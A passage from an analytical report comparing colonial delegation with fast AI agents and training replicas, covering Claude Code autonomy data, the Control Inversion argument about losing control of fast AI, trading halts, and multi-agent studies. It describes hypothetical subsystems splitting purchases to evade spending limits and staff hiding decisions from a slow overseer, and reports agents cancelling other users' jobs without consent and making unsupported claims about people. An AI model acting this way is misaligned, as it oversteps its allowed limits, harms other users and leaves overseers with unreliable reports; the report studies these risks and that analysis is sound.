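5. The optimiser limits the size of each step, so a runaway model moves at a nearly constant speed per unit of learning rate. It therefore leaves the region where training works after a fixed total of learning rate, whatever the lag.

They prove the limit on the bias under certain smoothness conditions, but they only assume the push in the same direction. Their analysis shows that this assumption can fail. In a simplified version of GRPO with large groups of answers, one source of bias reinforces the last move on problems that the model solves less than half the time and opposes it on easier ones.

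The collapse times are also approximate, because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to a synchronisation. With S at 32, a collapse recorded "at update 32" may have happened anywhere in the first 32 updates. Most settings had only one run each, though repeat runs of the larger model with S at 32 gave the same times. A different model, Qwen3-8B, became unstable in the same range of products when S was 16, but its runs lasted twice as long before collapsing. Engineers would have to measure these constants again for each model.

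Decisions per reply treats every decision as equal, and these results suggest that the size of decisions counts as well as their number. A closer measure of how far a subsystem can move before it hears back would be

movement per reply = reply time × decision pace × average size of a decision

By this measure, 32 updates at a learning rate of 0.05 count the same as eight at 0.2, and both settings were stable. A subsystem that runs a thousand times faster need not drift any further from the information its centre has if each decision is a thousand times smaller.

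The same correction would apply to governors, since Sir Bartle Frere's one decision to go to war mattered more than any number of licensing rules. But it is hard to quantify, because acts of government have no common scale of size like the one a learning rate gives to model updates.

### Updates that point the same way

The number of steps times their size gives the total distance a model moves only if every step goes in the same direction. If the directions are random, the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps, as the distance between DiLoCo replicas does. After 32 equal steps, a model is 32 step lengths from its starting point in the first case and typically about 5.7 in the second.

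Xu and colleagues found that stale answers push training towards the first case. They compared the direction of each gradient with the previous one. Without lag, successive gradients were almost at right angles throughout training, so each update moved in a new direction, but with lag they often lined up. In the run with a lag of 8, the alignment rose sharply around step 180, about 40 steps before the collapse.

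Gradient alignment control (GAC) reduces the alignment between successive gradients without reducing the lag. If a new gradient lines up moderately with the last one, GAC shrinks only the part they have in common. If they line up very strongly, it skips the update. Training with GAC remained stable at a lag of 32, where ordinary GRPO collapsed. At a lag of 16, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GAC averaged 53.7 per cent on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0 for ordinary GRPO and 53.8 for training without lag.

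Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a different method, which set tighter limits on updates for the tenth of the pieces of text whose probabilities had shifted most since the model wrote them. Their best version scored 34.8 per cent on a mathematics competition at a lag of 8, compared with 35.8 per cent at a lag of 1.

A long lag therefore becomes dangerous when the trainer keeps moving in one direction on old information, but the lag alone is not enough to make training fail. A centre might apply this to standing instructions by allowing a subsystem to act freely while it waits, but not to keep moving further in the same direction. However, alignment is an unreliable warning sign. Song and colleagues found that in runs close to the stability limit, it stayed low for most of training and rose only around the collapse.

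### Drifting parameters and conflicting goals

None of these results is evidence of divergence. DiLoCo's replicas each train on a share of the same data, and all learn to predict text. A model that collapses in reinforcement learning gets worse at earning the same reward. None of the experiments tested whether a copy competently pursued some other aim.

Distance between parameters is a poor guide even to performance. When Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues compared versions of their method, their formula correctly predicted the order of the distances between replicas, but training performance did not follow that order. They then measured how much the replicas' outputs differed. Two models can have different parameters and behave alike, so a claim about their goals would need evidence from behaviour.

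Model merging, in which developers train copies of one model for different tasks and then combine them, comes a little closer to the case of different aims. According to Horoi and colleagues, the combined model often does worse on each task than the copy that specialised in it, and the problem grows with more copies and longer separate training. They also tried a merging method designed to preserve what each specialist had learned. In DiLoCo it worked less well than a simpler method without that feature (a loss of 2.986 against 2.929), which makes sense if the replicas had not specialised. But being better at programming than at translation does not give a copy aims that conflict with its centre's.

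Averaging works because the copies start from the same parameters and usually stay close enough that the average of their parameters is also a good model. Empires had no equivalent. The British government could instruct, overrule or dismiss Douglas, but it could not average what he and the governor of the Cape had learned that summer and transfer the result into both men's minds.

The centre in DiLoCo also replaces every replica's parameters at the end of each round, and the replicas cannot prevent this. These resets stop small differences from building up over many rounds, though whether they could protect a copy's values is a separate question. The finding that 240 steps apart does little harm is therefore weak evidence about a subsystem that its centre cannot overwrite, because the changes made during each wait would add to the earlier ones.

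## AI agents working between human replies

Replicas in a training run exchange parameters on a schedule that engineers set. An AI agent, a model equipped with tools such as a command line or an email account, instead exchanges messages with a person, who may be away. People now leave agents to work alone often enough to test the third premise, that fast AI subsystems can have ratios of message delay to decision time like an empire's, even over short distances.

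### A machine as the centre, and a person

Claude Opus 5, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, writes 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and has a fast mode about 2.5 times quicker. A supervisor who reads 240 words a minute takes in roughly five tokens per second, so an hour of the model's uninterrupted output at standard speed would take about ten hours to read. This tenfold difference is far smaller than the million-fold speed-ups that Keith Henson and Jacob Cannell had in mind.

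A step takes much longer than a token. The table uses five seconds per step, which is enough for about 260 tokens at Opus 5's standard speed if the tool responds at once. Real steps vary widely in length, and a single software test can run for minutes. The last column gives the distance at which a light-speed signal would take the same time to travel out and back.

| Centre | Reply time | Decisions per reply | Equivalent distance |
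|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that answers instantly over a long link | 0.2 seconds | 0.04 | 30,000 km |
| An AI coordinator that takes one step to answer | 5.2 seconds | 1.04 | 780,000 km |
| A person at the screen | 1 minute | 12 | 9 million km |
| A person who answers after an hour | 1 hour | 720 | 540 million km |
| A person who answers the next morning | 16 hours | 11,520 | 8.6 billion km |

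An agent whose user is in a one-hour meeting down the corridor goes as long without a reply as an agent well beyond Mars reporting to a machine on Earth that answers instantly.

With an AI coordinator, the link accounts for only 4 per cent of the reply time. Even very small models take time to respond. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which compares more than 250 models, lists Tiny Aya Global as the quickest to begin an answer, and the company's *Comparison of Models* puts its time at 0.19 seconds. A signal can travel through optical fibre to the far side of the Earth and back in about that time. So the speed of light is not yet the main source of delay between agents, or between agents and people, where the slow part is the human reply.

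The numbers are smaller if the unit is a finished task. GPT-6 Luna, set to low effort, has the shortest time per task in Artificial Analysis' late-2026 listing, at 0.6 minutes. At that rate it would complete 100 tasks in an hour, which is still a lot for a person to come back to. The models at the top of the company's intelligence ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, do not have the shortest times.

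### How long people leave agents alone

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's programming agent, Claude Code. The unit of measurement is a turn, which begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, or nine five-second steps, and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes (about 300 steps) to over 45 minutes (about 540 steps). It then declined somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

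The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that existing ones could already work alone for longer than people let them. Turn length is a rough measure because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and several agents working in parallel complete more steps than one agent would in a turn of the same length. The figures also stop in early 2026, before the release of Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

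Turn length is how long an agent works between one human input and the next, so it is closer to a message interval than to a reply time. When Claude Code stops to ask a question, it makes no decisions while it waits, so decisions per reply are zero even if the user takes a whole weekend to answer. The 720 in the table applies only to an agent that sends a report and keeps working while it waits for a reply.

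As users gained experience, they seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. In about 20 per cent of sessions, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Some of the shift may come from people changing a default setting they disliked, and experienced users may interrupt more because their tasks are harder.

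The agent also stopped itself to ask for clarification, and did so more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This is somewhat like a governor writing home, but the agent waited for the answer before continuing.

To find out what agents do in other companies' products, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions by agents) from its public programming interface and had Claude classify them. About 73 per cent appeared to involve a person in some way, but this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

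That last figure better indicates how many decisions a late answer would miss. If 0.8 per cent of an agent's steps were irreversible, about six of the 720 steps it takes in an hour would be. That is a high rate compared with James Douglas, who had perhaps dozens of questions in 114 days that he would rather have referred home, though most emails to customers matter less than most proclamations. The share of irreversible steps also varies widely between agents, from perhaps none for one that edits files in a test folder to nearly all for one that answers customers.

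Most comparable measurement outside Anthropic has also looked at Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn in almost the same way, as a run of consecutive command-line interactions bounded by human input, and focuses on the longest turns. It combines Claude Code usage records with signs of productivity from GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A later Anthropic study draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. All of this evidence is about programmers, who can run code to see whether it works. Lawyers and doctors can't check an agent's output as easily, so they might let it work alone less, or just as much but with less checking.

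### What waiting does to a fast agent

An agent that must wait for some of its answers loses time in a way that is easy to calculate. Let t be the length of a step, T the reply time and q the share of steps for which it has to stop and ask. Each step then takes t + qT on average, including the waiting. With N = T/t, the number of decisions it could have made during one reply,

share of time spent working = 1/(1 + qN)

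By default, a Claude Code user has to approve every action, so q is one. Even a user who always answers within five seconds halves the agent's speed, so it isn't surprising that people turn the setting off.

Suppose instead that the agent asks only before irreversible steps, with q at 0.8 per cent. It then works 91 per cent of the time if answers take a minute, and 15 per cent if they take an hour. With hour-long waits, making the agent ten times faster would increase its output by only about 15 per cent, because it already spends most of its time waiting. At the agent's original speed, halving either the reply time or the number of questions would increase output by about 74 per cent.

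Once agents are fast, their users gain much more from being asked fewer questions than from further speed. An agent loses less time if it has other work to do while it waits for a reply, but only until all its jobs are waiting for the same person to reply.

That person can also run out of time. At two minutes per question, someone who does nothing else can answer 30 an hour. One agent working nonstop at five seconds a step would produce about six questions an hour, so the person can keep up with about five such agents. A single agent ten times faster would produce about 60, twice what the person can answer. When questions arrive faster than the person can answer them, they pile up and the reply time keeps growing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds an economic model around this limit. In the model, the scarce resource is human time for steering and checking, which does not grow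 as agents produce more.

Better displays help with only part of the problem. *Relic* (2026) describes trials in which people used an interface to follow an organisation of AI agents, inspect evidence and make the decisions that needed human judgement. The interface made the work easier to understand, but in some cases the agents had moved on while the person was still thinking. Users could pause the whole organisation to keep the facts from changing while they decided, but everything then ran at human speed. The trials were exploratory and did not measure this slowdown, but based on the formula, it would probably be large if every important decision needed a pause.

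### The slow chief executive

In his 2025 paper *Control Inversion*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, uses this difference in speed to argue that people could not control superintelligent AI. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the company's rate. In Clark's (2025) retelling in *Import AI 435*, the staff mean well but develop bureaucratic ways around their boss and try to move as much authority as they can to themselves, so that the company can run in real time.

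When the chief executive takes an hour to answer, the staff wait just over two days in their own time. Eight hours of the chief executive's sleep last nearly 17 days for them, and a 55-hour delay would last 114 days, as long as Douglas waited.

The story has several steps, and they need different things to be true:

| Step | What it needs besides a difference in speed |
|---|---|
| More happens between the chief executive's answers | Nothing |
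| Waiting for answers wastes more of the staff's time | Work that depends on those answers |
| Staff settle more questions themselves | A wish to get the work done |
| The chief executive understands less of what goes on | A limit on how much one person can read |
| Staff hide decisions, or resist when the chief executive tries to take them back | Aims of their own, or orders that put output ahead of obedience |

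The first four steps work with perfectly loyal staff. Aguirre separated the loyal case from the disloyal one in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *AI: Autonomous or controllable?* (2025). He said that if he ran a thousand times faster than his supervisors and didn't want to be controlled, they could not control him. Even if he wanted to be a good employee, he would wait hours or days for each bit of feedback. If asked to invent a fusion reactor, he might want to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100, but he would probably just decide for himself.

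I think that example is right about discretion but weaker on control. A loyal engineer who had to guess could choose the option that was easiest to change, record the choice and ask for a rule to cover the next such question. The chief executive would have less say in the details but could still reverse the decision. The company would take power away from its boss only if the last row of the table also applied. The abstract of *Control Inversion* says the story illustrates goal divergence as well as speed and limited bandwidth, so the story can't show the effect of speed alone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists the failure of a control loop and the misalignment of goals as different ways to lose control.

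The fourth row also has a more troubling reading, which doesn't require disloyalty. A chief executive who sees a one-page summary of two weeks' work depends on whoever wrote it, and even an honest writer may leave out the very thing the chief executive would have objected to. Aguirre argues that even with perfect alignment, human control over a superintelligence would be either impossible or meaningless. This is probably the strongest argument for "meaningless", because the chief executive could sign every decision without being able to judge any of them.

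How much this matters depends on the kind of control. *Control Inversion* lists five requirements: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. Speed harms understanding most, because people have more to understand in each hour. It also makes overriding harder when decisions are irreversible, because the override has to arrive before the decision takes effect. Shutting the system down takes one short message, which may arrive late, but the sender does not need to have read everything first. A limit set beforehand works at any speed, provided someone thought of the right one.

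The evidence from Claude Code supports the first three steps but doesn't cover the last. Users themselves gave the agents more authority, by changing a setting that had slowed work down. Anthropic's own staff also intervened less over time, from 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Sensible delegation would produce this pattern, but so would the early stages of the process Aguirre describes, so these figures don't show whether the last step will follow.

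The comparison also leaves out people's ability to pause an AI system. No chief executive can freeze the staff overnight and find the company exactly as it was the next morning, but the users in *Relic*'s trials could do roughly that. When people can pause a system, a difference in speed makes control burdensome, and they lose it only if they are unwilling or unable to accept the burden. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which treats enough time to intervene as a condition of meaningful human control, attributes the unwillingness to competition, which leaves no time for checking. The inability can come from dependence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

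### Trading programs and automatic halts

Share trading has used machines that act faster than their supervisors for much longer. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, began installing new software on its eight order-routing servers but missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, orders meant for the new software triggered old code on that server, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million, about $10 million a minute.

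That is roughly 1,500 trades per second, so in the ten seconds it takes to read an alarm and reach for a telephone, the program would have made about 15,000 more. When Knight's engineers intervened, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Staff had well over an hour to catch the mistake before trading began, but no realistic chance of doing so afterward.

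Exchanges deal with this speed by stopping trading automatically. Under US rules, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close halts the whole market for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent halts it again, and a fall of 20 per cent closes it for the day. Shares in most large companies must also trade within 5 per cent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share's price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

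A halt of this kind starts without a human decision, so it can act at the machines' pace. It then reduces their decision pace to zero while people and other programs catch up. It can work quickly. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a safeguard on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major share-index contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

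But the pause applied only to that contract. Between 2.40 and 3 pm, according to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2.40 levels. The market-wide halt never came into effect because it then required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point.

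An automatic halt compares one measured quantity with one threshold, and someone has to choose both in advance. The exchanges' limits are based on prices, but Knight's problem was the number of shares it was buying and selling. Prices did move sharply in some of the 154 stocks affected, though a firm can ruin itself without moving prices far. A limit on Knight's total holdings would have caught the fault early. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders.

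Automatic trading halts can also do harm. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading in 471 shares and funds a total of 1,278 times. Many of the funds held shares that had also stopped trading, so dealers could no longer tell what the funds were worth. Regulators had written the rule for sudden price moves in single shares, and it worked badly when hundreds moved at once.

People can set similar limits for agents, such as a spending cap, an hourly email limit or a ban on deleting files. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends bounded permissions and automated monitoring so that supervisors don't have to approve every action, which is also why exchanges use trading halts. A spending cap would stop an agent from buying the same part 4,000 times, but not from buying the wrong part once, within budget, and designing a machine around it while its user slept.

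## From freedom to act to conflicting goals

An agent that buys the wrong part while its user sleeps is still trying to do what the user asked, whereas a colony that breaks away no longer shares its capital's goals. Premise 4 is that the conditions that turned delay into independence in empires also hold for AI. Supporting it requires explaining how a subsystem could come to have different goals from its centre, and slow replies alone do not explain that.

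The table gives invented examples of the three things that "independence" can mean.

| | A governor | An AI subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Sets a licence fee before London can answer, choosing the one he thinks London would want | Chooses a cheaper supplier while its supervisor is in a meeting, because the supervisor wants to save money |
| Divergence | Comes to care more about a local company's profits than about the Crown's interests | Comes to pursue a high score on its own tasks even where this harms the whole project |
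| Defection | Knows that London has forbidden a monopoly and enforces it anyway | Knows that a spending limit applies and splits a purchase in two to get round it |

Any one of these can occur without the others. A clerk in London who secretly favours the company has diverged, but he has no discretion if a minister reads and signs every letter. A governor who ignores an order because events have overtaken it may still be serving London's interests, which is defection without divergence. The subsystem that splits a purchase might likewise be trying to finish its user's job on time, so disobedience alone is poor evidence about goals.

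### Why a centre gives up control

A centre can have good reasons to delegate even to someone who does not fully share its goals. Suppose that every decision has a best answer, and that this answer shifts by a random amount with variance σ² from one decision to the next. The centre's order is N decisions old when it takes effect, so it fits the situation as it was N shifts ago. If the shifts are independent and average zero, their variances add up:

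expected squared error of the centre's order = Nσ²

A local agent sees the present situation but wants something slightly different, and always chooses an answer that is off by b, its bias:

squared error of the agent's choice = b²

Delegation is therefore better for the centre when

N > b²/σ²

With σ = 1 and b = 5, the threshold is 25 decisions. An order that is 10 decisions old has an expected squared error of 10, compared with the agent's 25, so the centre should keep control. At 100 decisions, the order's expected squared error is 100, so the biased agent is a much better choice.

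A higher decision pace does not always strengthen the case for delegating, because if the world does not also change faster, σ² per decision falls as N rises. The formula also lets the situation wander without limit. If the situation varies around a usual level, the centre's expected squared error need never exceed the variance V, as in the stale-order formula, so delegating to an agent whose b² is greater than V is not worthwhile, however long the delay.

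Rearranging the formula gives the largest bias b that a centre should tolerate, σ√N. With σ = 1, that is 2 when N is 4, and 10 when N is 100. A historian who compared many provinces might find more disloyal governors in the distant ones even if distance had never changed anyone's goals, because rulers had less reason to tolerate such men in nearby provinces. Long delay predicts discretion, but the formula takes b as an input and does not explain what makes it large or small.

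The centre can also let an agent choose within limits. For example, suppose the best import duty for a colony could be anything from 0 to 10 per cent, with every value equally likely, and the governor always wants a duty 2.5 points too high. If London fixes the duty at 5 per cent, the expected squared error is 8.3. If it leaves the choice to him, the error is 6.25. If it lets him choose any duty up to 7.5 per cent, the error falls to about 4.2, because the cap restrains him only when he would otherwise choose the highest duties.

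Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, studied a centre that can ask its better-informed agent before deciding. An agent who wants a different outcome has a reason to slant his answers, so some of his bias affects the decision even when the centre makes it. Dessein showed that the centre does better to delegate than to ask if the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the centre's uncertainty. This condition is much like the comparison of b² with Nσ², but it does not depend on delay, so a manager whose agent works in the next office can have the same reason to delegate. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the centre worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

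Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek found in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that decentralisation can be better than centralisation even when coordination is extremely important. In their model, a greater need to coordinate makes division managers communicate better with one another but worse with headquarters.

A centre can also lose control without delegating anything. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate both investigate a set of possible projects. If she finds out what the projects are worth, she chooses her favourite. If only he finds out, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. Let E and e be the probabilities that she and he find out, B her profit from her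 favourite project, and α the fraction of that profit she can expect from his favourite. Before the cost of her own effort, her expected profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

With E = 0.2, e = 0.8 and α = 0.5, she chooses the project 20 per cent of the time and approves his choice 64 per cent of the time. No project goes ahead in the other 16 per cent. She has the right to decide in every case, but he chooses about three quarters of the projects that go ahead. She can expect 52 per cent of B.

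Urgency makes this more likely. Aghion and Tirole show that when a project will soon lose its value, the superior stops investigating sooner and is more likely to approve the proposal without knowing whether it suits her. The same could happen to a person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day from a fast agent.

A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him also puts less effort into finding good projects. If their interests differ widely, he may withhold information that would help her investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, urgency affects who really decides, but it doesn't change α, an input that measures how well his choice suits her. They suggest that recruitment, training and career design might change α.

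### What set agents abroad against their employers

The records of the English East India Company, which held a monopoly on England's trade with Asia, give some idea of what made b large. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) uses its ships' logs, ledgers and letters to reconstruct 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833. The directors in London were six to eight months away from their ships in Asia, and years could pass before they punished anyone. Captains were supposed to deliver silver and gold to the Company's trading stations, load goods and sail home, but many stayed on and used the Company's ships to trade between Asian ports for their own profit.

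Captains did not record their private trade, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the ships' routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than average for its season and also returned to a port it had already visited after calling at others. By this test, 288 of 1,070 voyages (27 per cent) between 1680 and 1764 involved private trade. The proportion was 66 per cent among captains who already knew at least four of the regions on their route, and 26 per cent among those who knew none. This supports the measure, since private traders needed local knowledge, but some honest captains probably met both conditions through bad luck.

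Private trade rose and fell while captains still sailed the same oceans. Erikson told Columbia Magazine that captains were already trading for themselves by 1620, but the practice flourished after 1680, when the Company formally gave up trade between Asian ports and left it to individuals. The Company also allowed officers a large share of the hold for their own goods between those ports. Private trade declined after 1764, partly because the Company had become a territorial power with far greater resources and partly because new competitors had cut the profits. Slow communication made private trade hard to punish, but it cannot explain these changes by itself. However, the Company's conquests brought its power closer to the captains, which may have shortened the delay before someone could discipline them.

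Private gain was the clearest source of conflict, but it also gave the Company a hold over its staff. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, concludes that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the Company's contracts work, while salaries and the bonds employees posted before they started served little purpose. An employee with a profitable business on the side had a lot to lose if the Company dismissed him.

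For an AI subsystem, the closest counterpart to a governor's family fortune is a local measure of success. If developers train or instruct part of a system to maximise its own output, that part may do so at the expense of the whole, however quickly the centre replies. A threat to shut the subsystem down would work as the threat of dismissal did on governors only if the subsystem valued staying in operation, and the centre may not want it to have that goal.

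**Local allies.** Ship's officers carried home the market reports that the Company's merchants in Asia had prepared. Erikson and Bearman think that long months together probably made it easier for the officers and merchants to collude. Mentz describes William Monson as both a senior Company employee and a leading private merchant in Madras, at a time when the government found it hard to intervene among competing private interests.

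Local ties sometimes helped the employer. Wezel and Ruef (2017), in *Agents with Principles*, studied the records of more than half a million seafarers in the Dutch East India Company. When the company kept private trade subordinate to its hierarchy, monitoring reduced desertion. When it put private trade first, social bonds were more effective. AI subsystems that exchange thousands of messages with one another for every message from the centre could also form close working relationships. These would threaten the centre only if the subsystems gained something from working together against it.

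The captains had neither revenue nor troops, so they could delay a ship for a year but not found a state. The Company itself, as an agent of the British Crown, had both. It won the Battle of Plassey in 1757 and acquired the right to collect land revenue in Bengal in 1765. Fierce debate about the Company led Parliament to pass an act regulating it in 1784. Most AI agents today run on hardware that someone else owns and pays for, so they are more like the captains. A subsystem that operated its own power plant on Mars, or controlled money that its centre could not freeze, would be more like the Company.

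The Company's directors relied mainly on employees for information about Asia, so they could not easily tell bad luck from self-interest. The Company was no more honest in its own records. It most often reported a crew size of 99, because it had to pay extra fees for crews of more than 100, and it listed some ships at 499 tons to avoid having to carry a chaplain. An AI centre can keep a complete log of what a subsystem does, which no colonial office could, but the log is of little use if the subsystem works faster than anyone can read it.

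Moving the centre closer may not help. The Dutch company governed its Asian business from a headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta, which was much nearer to its agents than Amsterdam. According to Erikson and Bearman, this local centre drained profits, became corrupt and missed new markets, especially direct trade with China. The same could happen if developers placed a coordinating AI beside fast subsystems. Reply times would be short, but the people in charge would depend on the coordinator's goals and reports.

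The English captains' disobedience, however, helped their employer in the long run. Private traders were twice as likely as other captains to find new ports. When Erikson and Bearman removed their voyages from the trade networks for the periods beginning in 1712, 1720 and 1728, each network split into two unconnected parts. Removing the same number of other voyages to similar destinations did less damage. The directors had not planned this benefit, and they spent decades trying to stop the disobedience. Late ships disrupted their sales, and the fees they paid to shipowners for delays may have come to as much as 36 per cent of a season's profits. The delegation formula would count all such disobedience as a loss, because it assumes that the centre judges its own interests correctly.

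### Trouble without long delays or disloyal agents

Groups of AI agents can produce results that their users would object to even when no agent has turned against anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on the same model and worked towards the same goals.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, and the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

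Teams chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6 and 5 or less for the other two models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Across all five models, the single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the team. Allowing for testing reduced the gap to 18.4 points, adding the discovery of harm reduced it to 16.8, and adding attempts at repair reduced it to 3.9, so the three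 behaviours together accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. Attempts at repair produced the largest drop, which suggests that agents often saw a problem but left it alone because it lay outside their part of the work.

The 84 per cent may be too high. The model that read the transcripts had instructions to rely only on quoted evidence, but it also had the outcome of each run. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller (3 to 17 points), and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

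The programmers in the basic team could not message anyone while they worked, but that does not seem to be the whole problem. When Srinivasan and colleagues gave all nine agents a group chat, the average safety score on the sepsis task rose by only 12.5 points, about half the gap, and the margin of error was wide enough to include no improvement. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, raised the score by 26.4 points, and adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 31.8. The programmers had kept too strictly to their own tasks, and the remedy was to give one of them more discretion, whereas the usual worry in an empire is that officials have too much.

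*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that had different goals from the start because each worked for a different user. In 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce, it compared one coordinator serving everyone with a team of separate agents that could message one another. The first two rows of the table give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible. The clinic row gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing theirs for good.

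| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for a software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 65.3 |

Different goals are only part of the explanation. Success at the clinic rose to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5 when the researchers told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish each booking before ending the call. Each agent still worked for its own patient. In the computing task, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 to 10 per cent as teams grew from four agents to sixteen.

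Some agents did act against other users' interests. In the same task, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it, although the users who lost their jobs would probably not have agreed to it. In a task where agents placed a group order or booking, more than half of the runs with Claude teams contained at least one claim about a person that the agent had no evidence for. Claude Opus 5 judged which claims lacked evidence, including those made by teams of Opus 5 agents, and the researchers did not check its judgements against those of humans. If these judgements are right, a centre can receive unreliable reports even from agents that have no personal wealth to hide.

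One result does depend on the timing of messages. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. In 94 to 99 per cent of the runs in which an order went through, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs. Agents that received the request in time honoured it 56 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 19 to 36 per cent for those that did not.

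These agents were close together, but they committed themselves before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read every waiting message. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request in 73 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 per cent when the researchers reran them without the rule. A short delay can therefore do harm when agents act quickly, even if their goals have not drifted.

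AI agents can also do badly because they think too much alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, asked groups of 50 GPT agents to choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents each had to send a job to one of two services. The larger could handle six jobs and the smaller two. When all nine agents saw the same record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger service in each of 24 runs, so three jobs failed each time and the smaller service went unused.

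Adam Ford, who writes about the future of technology, has suggested that a very large mind may split in control without splitting in values. Its parts would have to make many decisions locally because signals would take too long to cross the whole, but they could all still want the same things. In this report's terms, they would have discretion without divergence. The nine-agent teams are a small example, since their members shared a model and a goal but controlled separate pieces of the work. They also show that shared values may not be enough. Every part of Ford's large mind could want a fault repaired but leave it alone, thinking the repair was another part's job.

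## What AI subsystems can do that governors could not

If the centre of an AI system is itself a program, it can come close to stationing a copy of itself with a subsystem to answer questions on the spot, as the Colonial Office could not do with Lytton for James Douglas in Victoria. The centre may also be able to restore a subsystem to an earlier state or reread everything the subsystem has done. These abilities bear on premises 3 and 4, that fast subsystems will have an empire's ratio of message delay to decision pace over short distances, and that the other conditions for independence will hold for them too. They do not affect premises 1 and 2.

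### Consulting a local copy of the centre

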